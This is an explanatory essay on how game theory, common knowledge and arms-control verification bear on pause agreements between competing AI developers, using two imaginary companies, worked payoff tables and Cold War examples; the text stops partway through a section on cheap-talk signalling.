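# Common knowledge, verification and agreements between competing AI developers: what game theory and arms control show

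## What are payoffs, common knowledge and verification?

Companies and states competing to build advanced AI may each want to slow down or take costly precautions, but press on because each doubts that the others would do the same. An agreement between them would have to hold despite that doubt. The United States and the Soviet Union had little faith in each other's intentions, but in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Must the parties to such an agreement first know what the others really want, and know that the others know it too, or is it enough that each can check what the others do? Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides most of the vocabulary for answering this question.

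### One choice, three games

Two imaginary AI companies, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to pause work on their next and more dangerous system or race to finish it, without seeing the other's decision. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a party, as that party judges it. It includes everything the party cares about, so if Alder's directors dread a catastrophe, Alder's payoffs already reflect that. In each pair below, Alder's payoff comes first and Birch's second.

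| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Alder therefore does better by racing either way. The same is true for Birch, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Both racing is the only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A promise to pause does not help by itself, since each company would gain by breaking it.

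Now suppose both companies come to believe that whoever finishes the system may lose control of it. Each company's payoff from racing alone then falls from 5 to 2.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Alder races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder now does best by matching Birch, so both pausing is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to go after a hare alone. Each side prefers restraint if, and only if, it is confident enough that the other will restrain itself. Let q be the probability Alder assigns to Birch pausing. Pausing gives Alder an average payoff of 3q and racing gives 2q + (1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above one half. If pausing alone were a disaster for Alder, worth −3 instead of 0, Alder would need to be more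 than 80% sure that Birch would pause.

The last case uses the first table with one number changed. Birch expects to win an open race and thinks the danger is exaggerated, so it values the race at 4.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder races** | 5, 0 | 1, 4 |

This is *deadlock*, a game in which at least one side prefers an open race to joint restraint. Birch has no reason to sign even a well-drafted agreement to pause unless someone changes Birch's payoffs with a threat or a reward.

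An outsider who watched Alder and Birch race could not tell which payoff table applied to them, because racing is an equilibrium in every table. The remedy, however, depends on the table. Companies in a stag hunt need reassurance, and companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a way to make cheating unprofitable. In deadlock, companies have to bargain over the payoffs themselves before a pause is worth discussing.

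People disagree about which table fits the real contest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control bargain around superintelligence would be very unstable because the prize for racing ahead is too great. In other words, he thinks the temptation payoff is huge. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him and disagrees. It assumes that a joint pause is worth zero, winning the race with a controllable system is worth W, and losing is worth −W. Whoever wins also has some probability r of losing control, a catastrophe worth −D to everyone. Racing alone is then worth (1 − r)W − rD, which beats a joint pause only while r is below W/(W + D). For someone who thinks the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when r reaches 10%.

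The cost of losing does not appear in that formula, and the essay uses this to answer people who say fear of a rival's victory forces everyone to race. But that cost does affect how much trust a pause requires. On the same assumptions, and with D still nine times W, a developer who puts the risk at 12% should pause only if it is about 81% sure its rival will pause too. At a risk of 20%, it needs to be about 44% sure. So a developer whose estimate is just past the switching point is in a stag hunt, but it still needs strong assurance about its rival before it should pause.

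The values of W and D are also open to argument. A reader of the essay objected that a fast path to superintelligence might determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever, which would raise W. The author conceded that heads of AI laboratories may think this way but doubted that people in government do.

Two developers may have different values for W, D or r. A developer that puts the risk at 2% may be in a prisoner's dilemma while its rival, which puts it at 20%, is in a stag hunt. Neither can see the other's figures. This is a case of *incomplete information*, in which at least one party is unsure of another's payoffs. John Harsanyi gave the classic treatment of it in 1967 and 1968. Being unsure of Birch's payoffs is different from being unsure of its actions, such as whether it is racing this week. Alder could have a perfect view of Birch's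 data centres and still not know what Birch would do if both were free to stop.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Whether Alder and Birch can simply tell each other their payoffs depends largely on how they share the information. *Mutual knowledge* of a fact means that everyone knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but thinking they may be the only one who knows. Then one of them says it aloud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In symbols, if K(F) means "everyone knows F", mutual knowledge is K(F), and common knowledge is the whole infinite series K(F), K(K(F)), K(K(K(F))), ..., all true at once.

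The difference can decide whether Alder and Birch pause. Suppose they start in the prisoner's dilemma, and an independent laboratory then discovers that nobody could reliably control the system they are both building. This changes both companies' payoffs to those in the stag hunt table. The laboratory emails each company in confidence. Alder now wants to pause if Birch will, but it thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch got no email and is still racing because it believes the old payoffs apply. The chance that Birch pauses is therefore at most 40%, below the one half that Alder needs, so Alder races. Birch reasons the same way, so both race even though they would now rather pause together.

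Suppose next that Alder learns that Birch received the email, but Birch does not learn the same about Alder. Birch still thinks there is a 60% chance that Alder is uninformed, so it races. Alder can follow Birch's reasoning, so it races too. The pause fails even though both companies know the finding, because Birch doesn't know that Alder knows it. If the laboratory had announced the finding at a press conference with both companies in the front row, each would know it, know that the other knew it, and so on at every level. Joint racing would still be an equilibrium, so the announcement would make the pause possible but not guarantee it.

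*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gave common knowledge its standard mathematical definition, which uses chains of possible states of the world. Each chain starts with the actual state. The next is any state that one party cannot rule out, the one after is any state that the other party could not rule out if the previous state were the actual one, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that such a chain can reach. With the private emails, the laboratory's finding is not common knowledge, because Alder cannot rule out that Birch received no email, and a Birch with no email cannot rule out that the laboratory found nothing. Aumann also described the everyday way an event becomes common knowledge between two people, which is that both are present and see each other there.

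The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term in *Convention* (1969), defined common knowledge without requiring anyone to hold infinitely many beliefs. Vromen (2023) explains in *Reasoning with reasons* that Lewis required a public state of affairs, such as the press conference, that meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe that it took place, it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it indicates the fact in question to everyone. If the parties also have reason to think they draw conclusions in similar ways from similar background information, they have reason to hold all the higher-level beliefs about one another's beliefs, whether or not anyone works through them. Lewis later regretted the term because what people have reason to believe in this way may not be knowledge, or even true.

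Between rivals, the assumption about similar reasoning is the most doubtful. If Alder suspects that Birch's directors regard the laboratory as a front for Alder, then it is common knowledge that the press conference happened, but not that the system is dangerous.

Ordinary people do respond to the difference. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues had participants play butchers and bakers who could work alone for a small sure profit or try to work together for a larger one, which they earned only if their partner made the same choice. The experimenters varied how participants learned about the payoffs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, some bakers heard the price of hot dogs from a messenger and knew nothing of what the butcher had heard, others had one or two further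 layers of "he knows that you know", and the last group heard the price over a public loudspeaker. In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), lead author Kyle Thomas said that about 15% chose to work together with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge.

A repeat of the experiment in 2019 found the same order across the four levels, but much smaller differences between them. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the results as 39%, 43%, 55% and 70%, from 247 participants after the researchers excluded 345 others. The effect looks real, but its size is uncertain, and strangers playing online for small sums are in a very different position from two companies with a great deal to lose.

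People also mistake private knowledge for common knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of neighbours who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the drapes. They all know about it, but none knows that the others do. In one of the paper's studies, participants watched videos of security guards who saw a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or from hiding. Participants then judged whether the guards could hold a belief about each other's beliefs nested eighteen layers deep. When the guards were in plain view, 89.5% correctly agreed that they could, but 17.5% also agreed when the guards were hidden, which is wrong. A negotiator who makes this mistake will think the two sides have an understanding when they don't.

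The loudspeaker helped because the butchers and bakers were in a stag hunt. In other games, common knowledge of payoffs can prevent cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but whoever receives help first has nothing to gain by returning it. Both understand this, so neither helps and both lose part of the crop. If the farmer with the later harvest had been mistaken about her neighbour's incentives, she might have helped him.

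### Four things to know about a rival

"Knowing what Birch is up to" can mean several things, and arguments about AI agreements often switch between them. Alder may know Birch's *payoffs*, such as whether Birch prefers a joint pause to an open race. It may know Birch's *capabilities*, such as how many chips Birch owns and how soon it could finish the dangerous system if it tried. It may know Birch's *present actions*, such as whether Birch began a large training run on Monday. If the two have agreed on a rule, Alder may also know whether Birch is in *compliance* with it.

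Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. Suppose the rule forbids training runs above a certain amount of *compute*, the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems. *Monitoring* means gathering evidence about what another party is doing, and it might show Alder that Birch's largest data centre is drawing full power. *Verification* means judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping the agreement. Birch might be using the power for a forbidden training run, or to serve many customers of its existing product. A vague rule makes that judgement harder, however good the evidence is.

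Whether rivals must share beliefs about one another's incentives is a question about payoffs. Monitoring and verification provide knowledge of actions and compliance, and some information about capabilities. Rivals can only infer payoffs from this, and the inference is weak. If Birch pauses under close inspection, it may sincerely prefer the pause, or it may want to race but expect to get caught.

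One answer is that shared beliefs about incentives have to come first. Unless Alder believes that Birch prefers a joint pause, and believes that Birch believes the same of Alder, it has to treat any offer as a possible trick to slow it down. On this view, inspection does not solve the problem, because a party that wants to race will look for gaps in the rules, and a party in deadlock will not agree to inspection.

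The opposing answer is that reliable checking makes such beliefs unnecessary. Suppose Alder could spot a breach within days and restart its own work at once. Pausing alone would then do it little harm. If the payoff for pausing alone rose from 0 in the stag hunt table to, say, 0.8, the probability Alder must assign to Birch pausing would drop from one half to one sixth. Even if Birch had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it would no longer be tempted to breach, because it can get the 5 for racing alone only while Alder is paused. Alder could then sign without knowing what Birch wants, provided that the checks catch a breach early enough for the restart to matter.

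## Does cooperation require common knowledge of payoffs in theory?

Many game theorists used to assume that cooperation requires common knowledge of payoffs. In 1987 Robert Aumann wrote that common knowledge of the model underlies all of game theory. Aumann and Brandenburger withdrew that claim in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) and worked out what players need to know for their choices to form an equilibrium.

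Their simplest result is that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, then the players' choices form an equilibrium. "Rational" means that a player picks whatever gives it the highest expected payoff given its beliefs, and "knows" means that it assigns probability 1. The result follows because a rational player makes the best response to what it thinks the others are doing, and here it is right about that. So no player could gain by changing its own choice alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

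For this, Alder and Birch each have to know what the other is choosing. Their choices must therefore be mutual knowledge, but nothing has to be common knowledge. Alder does not have to know Birch's payoffs, that Birch is rational, or whether Birch knows what Alder is doing.

The theoretical case for verification is that it can sustain cooperation between developers who don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose Alder and Birch have stag hunt payoffs, both have paused, and each has reliable inspectors in the other's data centres. Alder sees that Birch has paused, so Alder does best to stay paused, and the same goes for Birch. Alder needs to know that Birch has paused, but not whether it did so because it fears the system or because its investors insisted.

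But the result also applies to a race. If the inspectors report that both companies are racing, each does best to go on racing, and that is an equilibrium too. Seeing what a rival does can therefore keep a pause going but can't start one. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, two players get 2 each by matching on one action or 1 each by matching on another. In the case described, they know each other's choices and are at the outcome worth 1 each.

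The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case, because joint restraint in a single round is not an equilibrium. Better information about Birch only makes Alder more certain that racing is its best choice. Checking helps only if the others respond to a breach in a way that harms the violator more than the breach benefited it, which depends on how fast they can find the breach and react.

### When the parties cannot see each other's choices

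Before a pause begins there may be nothing to inspect, so each company has to predict what the other will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call this prediction a conjecture, meaning the probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions. They ask when the conjectures form an equilibrium, so that every action a player thinks possible for its rival is a best response for that rival.

With two players, both sets of payoffs, both players' rationality and both conjectures have to be mutual knowledge. Suppose Alder and Birch have the stag hunt payoffs, so pausing is better for a company that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. Suppose also that each puts that chance at 70%, and each knows this about the other. Birch then knows that Alder, being rational, will pause, so Birch should put the chance at 100%, which contradicts its conjecture of 70%. The only pairs of conjectures consistent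 with this reasoning are both 0%, both 50% and both 100%. All three are equilibria, and the reasoning gives no grounds for choosing among them.

With three or more players, payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge. The players must also have a *common prior*, which means that any difference between their probabilities comes from a difference in their information.

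One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong when players' conjectures about each other's choices are not common knowledge. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if they match, and Colin wins if they don't. A third player, Matt, can take a sure payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. In equilibrium Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should refuse it. But Matt's information makes him think a match is 75% likely, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. The players' conjectures are not an equilibrium, even though everyone is rational, the payoffs are common knowledge and each player knows the others' conjectures. An agreement among three developers could have the same problem, since the third developer's decision may depend on whether it expects the other two to make the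 same choice.

None of these results requires payoffs to be common knowledge. When the players can see each other's choices, they don't need to know each other's payoffs. When they can't, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions require each to know the other's payoffs and much about the other's beliefs. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players could also happen to reach an equilibrium while knowing very little.

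The argument for the opposite view, that shared beliefs have to come first, starts from this difficulty of prediction. Someone who holds that view can accept everything above and reply that rivals begin in a race. To leave it, each must expect the other to leave too, and needs a reason to expect it. As with the laboratory's private emails, Alder has to guess both what Birch wants and what Birch thinks about Alder. The best-known argument that such guesses can ruin cooperation is the electronic mail game.

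### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, asked what happens when players get very close to common knowledge but don't reach it. In a version of his game with Alder and Birch as the players, only Alder's scientists can test whether anyone could control the new system. Before the test, both companies think there is a 50% chance that the system is dangerous. If it is safe, both companies have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and if it is dangerous, they have the stag hunt payoffs.

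When the test finds danger, Alder's computer automatically sends Birch a message. Birch's computer confirms receipt, Alder's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each company can see only how many messages its own computer has sent.

| System | Sent by Alder | Sent by Birch | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 50% |
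| Dangerous | 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Dangerous | 1 | 1 | 0.495% |
| Dangerous | 2 | 1 | 0.490% |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |

If the system is safe, Alder races. If Birch has received nothing, it compares the first two rows and concludes that the system is about 99% likely to be safe, so it races.

Now suppose Alder has found danger and sent its message, but has received no confirmation. Either its message got lost (0.5%) or Birch's reply did (0.495%). Given that no confirmation arrived, the chance that Alder's message got lost is 50.25%, and in that case Birch has heard nothing and is racing. So Alder can put the chance of Birch pausing at 49.75% at most. It needs more than 50% to pause, so it races.

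Next, suppose Birch has received Alder's message and replied, but has heard nothing more. Either its reply got lost or Alder's second message did. The chance that its reply got lost is again 50.25%, in which case Alder is in the position just described and races. So Birch races. The same argument applies after every further message. On average the computers send 100 messages before one goes missing, and the companies still race despite the many layers of "knows that the other knows" this gives them.

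A more reliable network doesn't make the pause possible unless it never loses a message. If ε is the chance of losing a message, a company waiting for a reply assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to its own last message having been lost, which is above one half for any ε greater than zero. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) shows that the result also holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all at once.

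The result depends heavily on the set-up, though. If Birch's computer never sent confirmations, Alder would be 99% sure that its one message had reached Birch. Alder could then pause whenever it found danger, and Birch could pause whenever it got the message. Confirmations prevent this because a company that receives no reply has reason to doubt that its last message arrived. According to *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, the players can also coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. With a 1% failure rate, a company that hears from the mediator is 99% sure the other has heard too.

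Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe two generals who must attack together, and argue that the coordination problem largely disappears if the generals can be relied on to follow orders. One general is ordered to attack whenever he learns that the enemy is unprepared, and the other to attack if he has received at least one message. Under these orders, they rarely fail to attack together. The problem returns when a general who has received no confirmation can reconsider. Companies under a binding rule with an automatic trigger would be closer to generals under orders, because without such a rule each company's directors can reconsider at every step.

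### How sure is sure enough?

The electronic mail game seems to make cooperation nearly hopeless, because few real announcements produce perfect common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) offers the standard solution, which replaces knowledge with belief of at least some probability p. A fact is *common p-belief* if each party believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that all the parties believe it this strongly, and so on through every further level.

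The confidence need not shrink at every level, even though 95% of 95% is only about 90%. Suppose the laboratory presents its finding on a video call, and whenever both companies are on the call and paying attention, each is at least 95% sure that both are. Each is then at least 95% sure of the finding, at least 95% sure that both are that sure, and so on at every further level. An event like this, which everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it happens, is called p-evident. The messages in the electronic mail game never produce such an event for p of one half or more, because the company still waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that the other is one message behind.

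The order in which one builds up the beliefs also matters. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) considers a weaker condition than common p-belief, in which Alder believes the fact, believes that Birch believes it, believes that Birch believes that Alder believes it, and so on, each with high probability. He constructs cases where this condition almost always holds but common p-belief never does for any p above one half. The two conditions differ because someone can be 60% sure of each of two things without being 60% sure of both together. A negotiator who collects assurances about each level separately may therefore still lack common p-belief.

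How high p must be depends on the game. Let L be what Alder loses by pausing instead of racing if Birch races, and let G be what Alder gains by pausing instead of racing if Birch pauses. If q is the probability that Birch pauses, Alder should pause when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which gives

q > L / (L + G).

In the original stag hunt, L and G are both 1, so the threshold is one half. The earlier thresholds of 80% and one sixth correspond to L values of 4 and 0.2. In a prisoner's dilemma, G is negative because racing is better even when Birch pauses, so no amount of confidence that Birch will pause is enough to justify pausing.

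Oyama (2015) states the general result in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, with this threshold as p. Suppose that, in some outcome, each player's action is its best response whenever it is at least p sure that the others will play their part. If it is common p-belief that the payoffs make this true, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose that outcome. So if Alder and Birch each need to be 50% sure, they need common belief in each other's stag hunt payoffs at a level of 50%, well short of certainty. The race also remains an equilibrium.

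Below one half the requirement almost takes care of itself. Morris cites a result for two players with a common prior who each know their own part of a fact, such as each company knowing its own payoffs. If the fact has probability F, the probability that it is common r-belief is at least

1 − (1 − F)(1 − r)/(1 − 2r), for any r below one half.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that both companies have stag hunt payoffs. If each company needs only a one-sixth chance that the other will cooperate, the probability that they have the necessary common belief is at least 93.75%. With a threshold of 45%, that minimum drops to 72.5%, and at 49% the formula gives no guarantee. A low threshold also weakens the electronic mail game's case against cooperation. A company waiting for a reply still puts the chance that the other got its last message at nearly one half, well above the one sixth it needs.

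If two companies each need to be 80% sure of the other, each has good reason to worry about what the other thinks it thinks. They can mostly stop worrying about this if they lower L, for instance by making sure that a company that pauses alone learns this quickly and loses little. Each side of the argument about verification is therefore right for some values of L.

### When doubt helps

Doubt about a rival's payoffs hinders cooperation in the stag hunt but can make it possible in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alder and Birch have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and decide every week for three years whether to pause or race. Both will race in the last week because nothing comes after it. Their choices the week before can't change that, so both race that week too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so they never pause.

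*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) adds a small doubt about what kind of player the other side is. Suppose Birch thinks there is a small probability δ that Alder is bound to play tit-for-tat, which means pausing in the first week and then copying whatever Birch did the week before. In fact, Alder is an ordinary company that would like to race. If Alder races while Birch is still pausing, everyone learns that Alder is ordinary, and by the backward argument both then race until the end. If Alder imitates tit-for-tat instead, Birch stays unsure, and Alder gets the benefits of a joint pause for longer.

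The paper puts a limit on how long before the end the cooperation can break down. Rescale the payoffs so that a joint race is worth 0 and a joint pause 1, and let a be the payoff for racing alone and b the payoff for pausing alone. The ordinary Alder will answer a pause with a pause as long as more than

(2a − 4b)/δ + 2

weeks remain. For Alder and Birch a is 2 and b is −0.5, so with a 10% doubt the figure is 62 weeks. If one also sets aside any equilibrium that some other equilibrium improves on for both companies, neither company races until at most 63 weeks remain. That gives them a joint pause for at least the first 93 of the 156 weeks. With a 5% doubt the guarantee covers only 33 weeks, and with a 1% doubt three years is too short for the formula to guarantee anything. Kreps and colleagues note that these limits are not tight, so cooperation may last longer.

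Even if Birch knows that Alder is ordinary, and Alder knows that Birch knows, both can still gain by acting as if Birch had doubts, provided Birch isn't sure that Alder knows this. Cooperation is rational until near the end as long as it is not common knowledge that Alder is ordinary. In this case, common knowledge of the payoffs would prevent the pause the parties want.

In a second version, the doubt is about the payoffs themselves. Each company thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers a joint pause to racing alone, which would give it stag hunt payoffs. This too can support a pause until the last few rounds, but only if each company is unsure about the other. If everyone knows that Alder would rather race alone, both race throughout, even if Birch secretly prefers a joint pause. Even when both are in doubt, racing from start to finish remains an equilibrium, because each will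 pause only if it expects the other to.

Uncertainty about when the contest ends can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat model directly in experiments, reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and judged that it predicted behaviour well.

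For AI developers, the doubtful assumption is that the game has many rounds and no single round decides the contest. If a few weeks of secret work could win it outright, Alder would have little reason to protect its reputation, and the game would be much closer to a single-round prisoner's dilemma. How a rival might deliberately build such a reputation depends on which signals of motive are hard to fake.

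### Where the shared knowledge goes

In all these models the players are unsure of something, yet each can still work out what to do. Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968 made this possible by giving each player a set of possible *types*. A type fixes the player's payoffs and its beliefs about the other players' types. Each player knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the others'.

Suppose Alder and Birch could each be one of three types. A company has a 25% chance of having prisoner's dilemma payoffs, in which case it always races. It has a 30% chance of being cautious, pausing only if it is more than 80% sure the other will pause, and a 45% chance of being relaxed, needing to be only more than 50% sure. Each company therefore has a 75% chance of preferring a joint pause to racing alone.

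Even so, none of them pauses. The chance of meeting a company that might pause is at most 75%, so a cautious company races. Only relaxed companies might then pause, and the chance of meeting one is 45%, so a relaxed company races too. If cautious companies needed to be only 70% sure, there would be an equilibrium in which both cautious and relaxed companies paused. Modestly better protection for a company that pauses alone could thus change the outcome from neither side pausing to each side pausing three quarters of the time.

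Neither company knows the other's payoffs in this calculation, but both use the figures 25%, 30% and 45%, and each relies on the other using them. Suppose Alder thinks the shares are 15%, 40% and 45%. The chance of meeting a company willing to pause is then 85%, so Alder might pause, expecting Birch to have made the same calculation. If Birch is still using the original figures, Alder will pause alone. Harsanyi's method therefore requires common knowledge of the probabilities instead of common knowledge of payoffs.

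Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, calls this the prior selection problem. Many starting probabilities are reasonable and no rule of rationality picks out one, so one party may think its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff. Aumann and Brandenburger take a milder view, treating a list of types as only a language for describing what players believe, which doesn't require anything about the real world to be common knowledge. They are right about the list, which can describe Alder's and Birch's figures even when the two don't match, but it doesn't help Alder decide unless Alder has some idea which figures Birch is using.

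### Which agreement?

Even if Alder and Birch have common knowledge of their payoffs and both want to pause, they still have to agree on what a pause is. Alder has more chips and would prefer a rule that delays the release of new systems. Birch has a product nearly ready and would prefer a cap on the compute used for training. Either rule is better for both than a race, but the pause fails if they adopt different rules.

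| | Birch delays release | Birch caps compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder delays release** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Alder caps compute** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both companies following the same rule is an equilibrium, whichever rule it is. In another equilibrium, each company insists on its own favourite with probability two thirds. They then adopt the same rule only four times in nine, and each gets about 1.67 on average, less than it would get from accepting the other's rule. Even with common knowledge of these payoffs, neither company can tell which rule the other will choose. They need a shared expectation that they will both adopt one particular rule.

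Torges applies a game of this kind to developers who want to prevent conflict between their future AI systems. If one developer clearly moves first, the other does best to follow. In a close race, both may commit before seeing what the other has done, and if they interact repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out for its preferred terms. They may also disagree about what is fair. One may favour the agreement that creates the most total value, while the other favours the one that divides it more equally. In this game, though, neither gains by abandoning a rule once both follow it, so the agreement needs little policing.

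Coordinating without common knowledge is harder when players have more options. Morris and Shin consider players who choose from a continuous range of actions and want to match one another as closely as possible, though some actions are better for everyone than others. The players can choose the best action every time if it is common knowledge which one that is, but if they have only common p-belief, however close p is to 1, then in the only equilibrium they take the same action whatever the circumstances. Developers deciding how much compute to allow might similarly agree on a round number and keep to it after the evidence had changed, because neither could be sure that the other would adjust by the same amount.

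Torges thinks present-day developers have one advantage over better-informed successors: they can't yet tell which agreement would favour them. The less Alder and Birch know about who will gain from a compute cap, the less they have to fight over, and the more easily they can accept the first workable rule somebody proposes.

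## Can rivals learn what each other wants?

Two rivals with stag hunt payoffs may both race because each wrongly thinks the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The psychologist Scott Plous argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were in this position, which he called a *perceptual dilemma*. In a perceptual dilemma, each side likes joint arms reductions best and disarming alone least, but believes the other would most like to be the only one armed (Plous, 1993, *The Nuclear Arms Race*).

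Better monitoring would not correct such a mistake. If the mistake led both Alder and Birch to race, each would see the other racing, as it expected.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1985) relied on a survey of the United States Senate, answers from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and a review of both governments' declarations. The 1993 article added surveys of Australian and Israeli legislators, who estimated what Soviet and American leaders preferred. But senators have reason to describe their own country as peaceful whatever it would do, and the stand-ins were not Soviet leaders. The Australians and Israelis were guessing from outside, and in another survey Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners more often saw a prisoner's dilemma. Plous also accepted that the prisoner's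 dilemma fitted the superpowers' preferences for much of the Cold War.

Some leaders discovered that they had misjudged the other side. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn, after three years as president, that many top Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of the United States.

### The spiral

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how such mistakes can reinforce themselves. Suppose Alder buys extra chips in case Birch tries to get ahead. Birch can't tell whether the chips are a precaution or preparation for a race, so it buys more too. Alder assumes Birch knows the first purchase was a precaution, so it sees no innocent reason for Birch's purchase and takes it as a sign of aggression. Each further purchase makes both companies more confident in the false belief that the other is aggressive.

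Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that this spiral is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones. If the two kinds of weapon are easy to tell apart, a state that only wants security can buy the defensive kind, and others can learn something about its aims from that choice. But rivals may disagree about which kind a weapon is, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missile defence.

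*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of doubt that contribute to conflict between rivals. Mistrust is doubt about a rival's aims or strength, misperception comes from seeing its actions imperfectly, and misunderstanding is doubt about what the rival has seen or how far it trusts you. In the paper's example, Athens builds up its navy and believes that Sparta sees this as affirming the status quo, but Sparta sees it as a threat. The misunderstanding would remain even if Sparta counted every ship correctly.

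Critics doubt that the spiral explains the nuclear arms race. Wohlstetter (1974) checked 51 declassified American predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers and found that most were too low, whereas one might expect fear to have made them too high. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues that other countries did not match American restraint and that the Soviet Union sometimes did the opposite of what one would expect from a spiral.

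These criticisms weaken the idea that each side simply reacted to the other, but they don't settle what the Soviet Union wanted. It was far behind in the early 1960s and could have kept building out of either ambition or fear. American estimates had also erred in the other direction in the late 1950s, when officials worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. Jervis (1988) warned that misperception can make leaders think that a dangerous policy is safe or that war is inevitable. If Alder pauses because it mistakes an exploiter for a frightened rival, the rival will not pause too.

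### Can they just tell each other?

The easiest way for rivals to correct mistakes about each other's motives is to talk, but a company that wants to exploit a pause can also claim to want one, with no penalty for lying. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found conditions under which talking still helps a great deal.

Here is their game with illustrative numbers. A company that races bears a cost c, whatever the other does. Each company knows its own cost but only knows that the other's could be anything from 0 to 1,000, with all values equally likely. Alder's payoffs are:

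| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 0 | −2,000 |
| **Alder races** | 1 − c | −c |

If c is below 1, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance, Alder races whatever Birch does. Otherwise, both Alder and Birch have stag hunt payoffs. If they don't communicate, they are still certain to race.

To see why, let p be the chance that Birch races. Alder does better by racing if its cost is below 1 + 1,999p. Since p is at least 0.1%, Alder races if its cost is below about 3. The same is true of Birch, so each company's chance of facing a racer is at least 0.3%. Any company with a cost below about 7 therefore races. Repeating this reasoning raises the minimum chance of facing a racer to 0.7%, then 1.5%, then 3.1%, and it reaches 100% after ten steps. Even a company with a cost of 900 races, because it expects the other to.

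The chain continues only if enough companies have costs just above those of the companies already racing. If all companies other than the one in a thousand had costs above 500, the chain would stop at once, and the rest could pause in equilibrium. A few exploiters therefore make a race certain only when the other companies differ widely in how much they dislike racing, and some dislike it very little.

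Now let Alder and Birch each send a "soft" or a "tough" message at the same time before deciding. With the numbers above, the following behaviour is an equilibrium:

| Cost of racing | Share of companies | Message | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 29 | 3% | Soft | Races |
| About 29 to 61 | 3% | Tough | Pauses only if both messages are tough |
| Above about 61 | 94% | Soft | Pauses only if both messages are soft |

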